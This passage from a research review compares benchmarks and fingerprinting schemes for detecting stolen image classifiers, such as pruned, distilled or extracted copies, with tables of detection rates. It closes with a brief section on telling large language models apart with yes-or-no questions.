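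Li and colleagues built ModelReuse to test ModelDiff. They started with two networks already trained on ImageNet, a ResNet18 and a MobileNetV2, and adapted each to two smaller datasets, Flower102 (102 kinds of flowers) and SDog120 (120 dog breeds). They retrained the last 10%, the last 50% or all of the layers, which produced 12 adapted models. From each of these they made three pruned versions, a quantized one, a distilled one with the same architecture, and an extracted one with a different architecture. They also trained 28 models from scratch, for a total of 114. To create unrelated pairs, they replaced one model in a related pair with one of a different origin.

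Guan and colleagues built the other benchmark, SACBench, to test SAC. They split the CIFAR10 training images in half, one half for the owner and one for the thief. For the extracted and unrelated models, they used four architectures (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet) and trained five models per architecture so that no result would depend on a single training run. The victim model classified 87.3% of images correctly, and the unrelated models averaged between 77.0% and 87.8%, depending on the architecture.

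| | ModelReuse | SACBench |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Flower102 and SDog120 | CIFAR10 |
| Kinds of copy in both | Exact, pruned, extracted from probabilities or labels | Exact, pruned, extracted from probabilities or labels |
| Kinds of copy in one only | Quantized | Fine-tuned, transferred, adversarially extracted |
| AKH against the best published scheme (TPR@5%) | Better on Flower102, about equal on SDog120 | About equal |
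| δ_C for stolen and unrelated pairs | Large overlap | Well separated |

The last row gives Godinot and colleagues' diagnosis of SACBench. With enough queries, the share of mistakes on which the suspect disagrees with the victim model is a good estimate of δ_C. AKH's score on a benchmark therefore depends on how far δ_C for stolen pairs is below δ_C for unrelated pairs. If δ_C were below 0.4 for every stolen pair and above 0.5 for 95% of unrelated pairs, AKH would catch nearly every copy at a 5% false positive rate.

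The two groups are well separated on SACBench, which favours schemes that query misclassified images. SAC is one of these schemes, so its inventors tested it on models that suited it especially well. The distances also vary much less on SACBench than on ModelReuse. Godinot and colleagues take this as a sign that SACBench's models may not be diverse enough, which could inflate the scores of schemes tested on them. The different mix of copies explains part of the remaining gap, because adversarial extraction is designed to defeat schemes that query near the decision boundary, such as IPGuard and ModelDiff.

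On ModelReuse, AKH equals or beats every published scheme even though the stolen and unrelated pairs overlap in δ_C, so separation in δ_C cannot explain the results there. The more elaborate schemes also struggle with the pairs that AKH gets wrong. Li and colleagues had already found that ModelDiff could not tell their extracted models from unrelated ones, and they remarked that extracting a model is almost the same as retraining it. Complex schemes have little room to improve on AKH for the easy copies, and their added complexity does not help enough on the hard ones.

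### A later test on other models

If AKH's success depends partly on the benchmark, its ranking should change on a different collection of models. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test. It proposes AnaFP, which pushes images across the victim model's decision boundary and calculates how far beyond it each one should lie. The paper compares seven schemes by AUC, using one victim model, 120 modified or distilled copies and 120 independent models for each task. Four of the schemes have no result on PROTEINS, a collection of graphs describing proteins.

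| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST (digits) | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| UAP | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 | – |
| AKH | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 | – |

On CIFAR-10, AKH barely beats IPGuard and falls well behind four more complex schemes. It does better on CIFAR-100, where it nearly matches UAP. IPGuard beats it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that modern classifiers seldom misread, so AKH has few mistakes to work with.

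Yang and colleagues both designed the winning scheme and chose the models, much as happened with ModelReuse and SACBench. They also gave AnaFP sample copies to calibrate on, including fine-tuned and distilled ones, whereas AKH uses only the victim model and labelled data. Most of the copies in their tests involved further training. These copies account for nearly all the differences in the table, since every scheme scored at least 0.999 on copies that were only pruned.

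## Which design choices change how many stolen models are caught?

To find out which parts of a scheme matter, Godinot and colleagues ran IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC, ZestOfLIME, their recombinations and AKH on the model weights released with ModelReuse and SACBench. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds and averaged the TPR@5%. Within each run, they calculated the share of copies caught for each victim model, then averaged those shares so that victims with many copies would not dominate the score.

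Most scores varied by 0.03 or less between runs. A new seed changes the queries but not the models in the benchmark, so these runs provide little evidence of how the scores would change with a different collection of models.

### Query sampling and the seed set

The choice of queries made the most difference. The clearest evidence is the comparison between AKH, which sends images that the victim model misclassifies, and a baseline that sends random images. With 100 queries, AKH catches 46% of the models that a thief extracted using only the victim model's labels, while the baseline catches 7%. For pruned copies, the rates are 91% and 71%. The baseline probably compares raw labels, as AKH does. If so, the whole gain comes from the choice of images.

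Misclassified images also improve schemes that alter their queries. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's adversarial search from misclassified images, its TPR@5% on ModelReuse rose by 10 points. They report this as a 14% increase, so the rate must have risen from about 71% to about 81%. Finding these images takes little effort.

The 10-point gain probably overstates how much this combination would help on new models. The researchers picked the combination from roughly 100, many of which did worse than the published schemes, and scored it on the same models they had used to pick it.

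The best seed set depends on the sampler. According to the conference poster for *Queries, Representation & Detection*, training images work better for adversarial schemes and test images work better for the rest. The poster gives no figures or explanation. A plausible reason test images work better for sampling misclassified images is that a classifier makes few mistakes on its training images, and many of those may be images that every model gets wrong. Guan and colleagues took SAC's queries from the training data, so SAC might do better with test images.

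### Representation and detection

According to the same poster, the representation "doesn't matter much". Replacing raw labels with pairwise distances or a full matrix of similarities changed the detection rate far less than changing the queries did.

This may hold only while the copy keeps the victim model's labels. Guan and colleagues retrained copies of a CIFAR10 classifier to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related set of small images. IPGuard could not test these copies, because the labels it checks for no longer existed. SAC's matrix separated them perfectly from unrelated models (an AUC of 1.00), but only when it used probabilities. With labels alone, its AUC was 0.9 for copies with only the last layer retrained and 0.0 for copies with every layer retrained. An AUC of 0.0 means that the stolen models looked less like the victim model than the unrelated ones did.

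In the tests by Godinot and colleagues, IPGuard and AKH caught every transferred copy by comparing labels, so those copies probably kept their original ten classes. The copies that Guan and colleagues adapted to CIFAR10-C, a distorted version of the same images, also kept those classes, and IPGuard had an AUC of 1.00 on them as well. Recognising a model is harder after a thief has moved it to a new task.

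Godinot and colleagues varied detection least, and they report no separate results for this part. Their poster lists better detectors among the next steps.

A later experiment suggests that detection can matter a great deal when the detector is a trained model. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared two such schemes. MetaV feeds the answers to all its queries into one neural network, whereas LiteGuard gives each query its own very small detector and averages their scores. On CIFAR-100, switching MetaV to the small detectors raised its AUC from 0.676 to 0.793, and switching LiteGuard to the shared network lowered its AUC from 0.936 to 0.809.

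Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about detection. Both schemes train their queries and detectors together, so changing the detector also changes the queries. The researchers also trained each scheme with only one model on the "stolen" side (the victim model itself) and one independent model. With so few models, a large shared network easily overfits. On two other tasks, MetaV with 30 trained models on each side did about as well as LiteGuard with five.

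### The number of queries

Most schemes improve quickly at first, then level off after about 50 queries on ModelReuse and 100 on SACBench. Godinot and colleagues infer that the best query budget depends on the benchmark and not on the scheme. Results varied less from run to run for schemes that use misclassified images than for schemes that use adversarial images, especially on SACBench.

A budget of 100 queries puts ZestOfLIME at a disadvantage, because it normally uses more than that on a single reference image. Its scores at this budget may be well below what it can achieve with more queries.

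ModelDiff and SAC get worse at detecting stolen models as the budget rises from 100 to 400 queries. The published graph labels its axis only up to 200, so the full size of the decline is unclear. Only schemes with a pairwise or listwise representation get worse in this way. Godinot and colleagues believe that a larger query set makes a model's answers more correlated with one another, whether or not the model is stolen. The distances for stolen and unrelated pairs would then move closer together.

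This explanation seems incomplete for SAC, which divides its total distance by the number of entries in the matrix. Adding more images of the same kind should leave the average gap between stolen and unrelated pairs almost unchanged and make each measurement more reliable. The gap would shrink only if the later images were less informative than the earlier ones, perhaps because the sampler had run out of good ones.

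### Results by type of theft

Detection rates differ widely between kinds of copy, and an average over a whole benchmark hides this. The table gives the TPR@5%, in percent, that Godinot and colleagues measured with 100 queries.

| Type of copy | Benchmark | Random images | IPGuard | ModelDiff | ZestOfLIME | SAC | AKH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
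| Quantized | ModelReuse | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned | SACBench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transferred | SACBench | 48 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Pruned | Both | 71 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 91 |
| Extracted from probabilities | Both | 46 | 64 | 59 | 74 | 81 | 78 |
| Extracted from labels | Both | 7 | 12 | 14 | 38 | 59 | 46 |
| Adversarially extracted from labels | SACBench | 6 | 2 | 16 | 29 | 100 | 92 |

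Every published scheme catches all exact, quantized and fine-tuned copies, so these copies can't be used to rank the schemes. Godinot and colleagues also consider transfer solved, although ZestOfLIME misses about a fifth of those copies. Pruning is close to solved, with the best schemes missing 6% of pruned copies.

Extracted copies are much harder to catch, particularly when the thief sees only labels. IPGuard catches 12% of those copies, yet its unweighted average over the eight rows is about 72%. A scheme can therefore score well on a benchmark with many easy kinds of copy while missing nearly all the hard ones. Godinot and colleagues argue that recognising a lightly altered copy and recognising an extracted one are fundamentally different problems. They add that reaching the same accuracy takes a thief very different amounts of work in the two cases.

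"Queries, Representation & Detection" also concludes that AKH "is on par or surpasses" all the earlier schemes. This is fair for IPGuard, ModelDiff and ZestOfLIME, which beat AKH only on pruned copies, and by at most 3 points. The claim is too strong for SAC, which scores at least as high as AKH throughout the table and has a detection rate 13 points higher on models extracted from labels. SAC's lead may come from its matrix, a different selection of images, or the probabilities it can use when the suspect model returns them.

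However, AKH beat SAC on Flower102 as a whole. The table combines datasets and scores each kind of copy against its own set of unrelated pairs, which in effect gives each row its own cut-off. An owner doesn't know how a thief made the suspect model and has to use one cut-off for every kind of copy, so the table somewhat overstates the rates for every scheme.

In the last row, SAC's rate rises from 59% for plain label extraction to 100% for adversarial extraction, and AKH's rises from 46% to 92%, although adversarial extraction should make a copy harder to recognise. This is probably because only SACBench includes adversarially extracted copies, while the row for plain label extraction also covers ModelReuse, where stolen and unrelated models are much harder to tell apart. The two rows therefore do not show that adversarial training makes a copy easier to catch.

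IPGuard's 2% in the same row is worse than chance, since flagging 5% of models at random would catch about 5% of the stolen ones. Guan and colleagues had already described how this can happen. Adversarial training makes the copy less sensitive to small changes to an image, so it may match the victim model's answers on altered images less often than an unrelated model does.

### SAC's own results

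The 2022 tests by Guan and colleagues support this reading of the extraction results. They used AUC and were run on CIFAR10 and on 100 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Extraction method | Dataset | IPGuard | SAC-w (misclassified images) | SAC-m (CutMix images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | CIFAR10 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From probabilities | CIFAR10 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
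| Adversarial | CIFAR10 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| From labels | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From probabilities | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Within a dataset, adversarial extraction is usually harder to detect than plain extraction, and never easier. The table also helps explain the 59%. A scheme with an AUC of 1.00 catches essentially every copy at a 5% false positive rate, so if the reimplemented SAC did as well on SACBench's label-extracted models, it must have caught fewer than 59% of those in ModelReuse.

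How good IPGuard looks depends heavily on the score used to evaluate it. Its AUC is 0.81, but AUC averages over all possible cut-offs, including ones that would flag half of all innocent models. At the stricter cut-off that Godinot and colleagues use, IPGuard catches only 12% of the models extracted from labels.

One of SAC's results seems to contradict the finding that misclassified images make better queries. In their test with only 100 ordinary CIFAR10 images, Guan and colleagues also scored a version of SAC that used the images unchanged.

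| Extraction method | Ordinary images | Victim model's mistakes only | CutMix images |
|---|---|---|---|
| From labels | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| From probabilities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Used alone, images that the victim model misclassified were no better than ordinary images for detecting stolen models. Guan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to too few samples. The victim model was right 87.3% of the time, so 100 typical images would include only about 13 mistakes, and fewer if they came from its training set. If so, about a dozen misclassified images did nearly as well as 100 ordinary ones, which fits the later finding that each misclassified image is more useful for detection.

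The full SAC-w reached 1.00 on label extraction, but it usually needs thousands of ordinary images to select from, and preparing the fingerprint took about 40 minutes on CIFAR10. The 100-image test cannot separate the benefit of having more mistakes from the benefit of keeping only those that SAC-w's surrogate models share. AKH uses no surrogates, which may be partly why it trails SAC on extraction.

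### Later schemes for classifiers

Godinot's draft doctoral thesis adds no new fingerprinting experiments. Its results differ from the conference paper's in one number, SAC's rate on adversarial extraction, which is 0 instead of 100%. This is probably a misprint, since the text still describes these copies as easy to detect with misclassified images.

AnaFP is the 2026 adversarial scheme that scored higher than AKH on all four datasets. Its results give a better idea of how far the findings carry over to other models. Yang and colleagues broke down the AUC by what the thief did to the copy.

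| Change to the copy | AnaFP | AKH | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.848 | 0.741 |
| Added noise, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.716 | 0.679 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.701 | 0.671 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 0.689 | 0.636 | 0.596 |

On SACBench, even random images caught every fine-tuned copy. Here, AKH and IPGuard both have trouble catching fine-tuned copies, and more trouble when the thief combines fine-tuning with another change. How hard a type of theft is to detect can therefore vary between collections of models, depending on how long the thief trains and how similar the unrelated models are. Adversarial training also hurts AKH far more here than adversarial extraction did on SACBench, although AKH's results varied widely between runs.

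Distillation remains the hardest case for all three schemes, which agrees with the extraction results of Godinot and colleagues. When the thief prunes the model before distilling it, AKH comes second of the seven schemes tested, so AnaFP's advantage, which is large on fine-tuned copies, is only about 0.05.

*LiteGuard*, by Yang and colleagues, cites the QuRD work but does not test AKH. It compares the LiteGuard method on CIFAR-100 with MetaV, IPGuard and two other adversarial schemes, using 91 stolen models and 100 independent ones. LiteGuard's AUC is 0.786 for distilled copies and at least 0.955 for every other kind of stolen model. When the models predict a property of proteins instead, its AUC for distilled copies drops to 0.534, barely better than guessing.

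*IrisFP* (2026) covers more image data, testing five datasets and six ways of modifying a stolen model, again including distillation and adversarial training. These wider tests address part of the complaint that benchmarks are too easy. But Yang and colleagues built new collections of models for both AnaFP and LiteGuard, so those scores aren't directly comparable with scores from ModelReuse and SACBench. Godinot and colleagues' released code would allow a common test. Their poster shows how to score AKH with a single command on a third benchmark, TinyImageNetModels.

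### Language models

Three of the QuRD researchers, Le Merrer, Penzo and Trédan, also worked with Gurvan Richardeau on *The 20 Questions Game to Distinguish Large Language Models* (2024), which uses a short list of harmless yes-or-no questions to decide whether two services run the same model. Drawing up to 20 questions at random from existing benchmarks gave nearly 100% accuracy. Two more careful methods of choosing questions needed about half as many to tell 22 models apart.

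In principle, five yes-or-no answers could give each of 22 models its own pattern, because five answers allow 32 combinations. Real models agree on many questions, so an owner needs more than five, but choosing questions on which models disagree reduces the number, as better queries do for image classifiers. However, distinguishing known models is easier than recognising a copy that someone has altered to hide its origin. A thief who controls both a language model's weights and the service that runs it can defeat fingerprints that have no protection against deliberate evasion.
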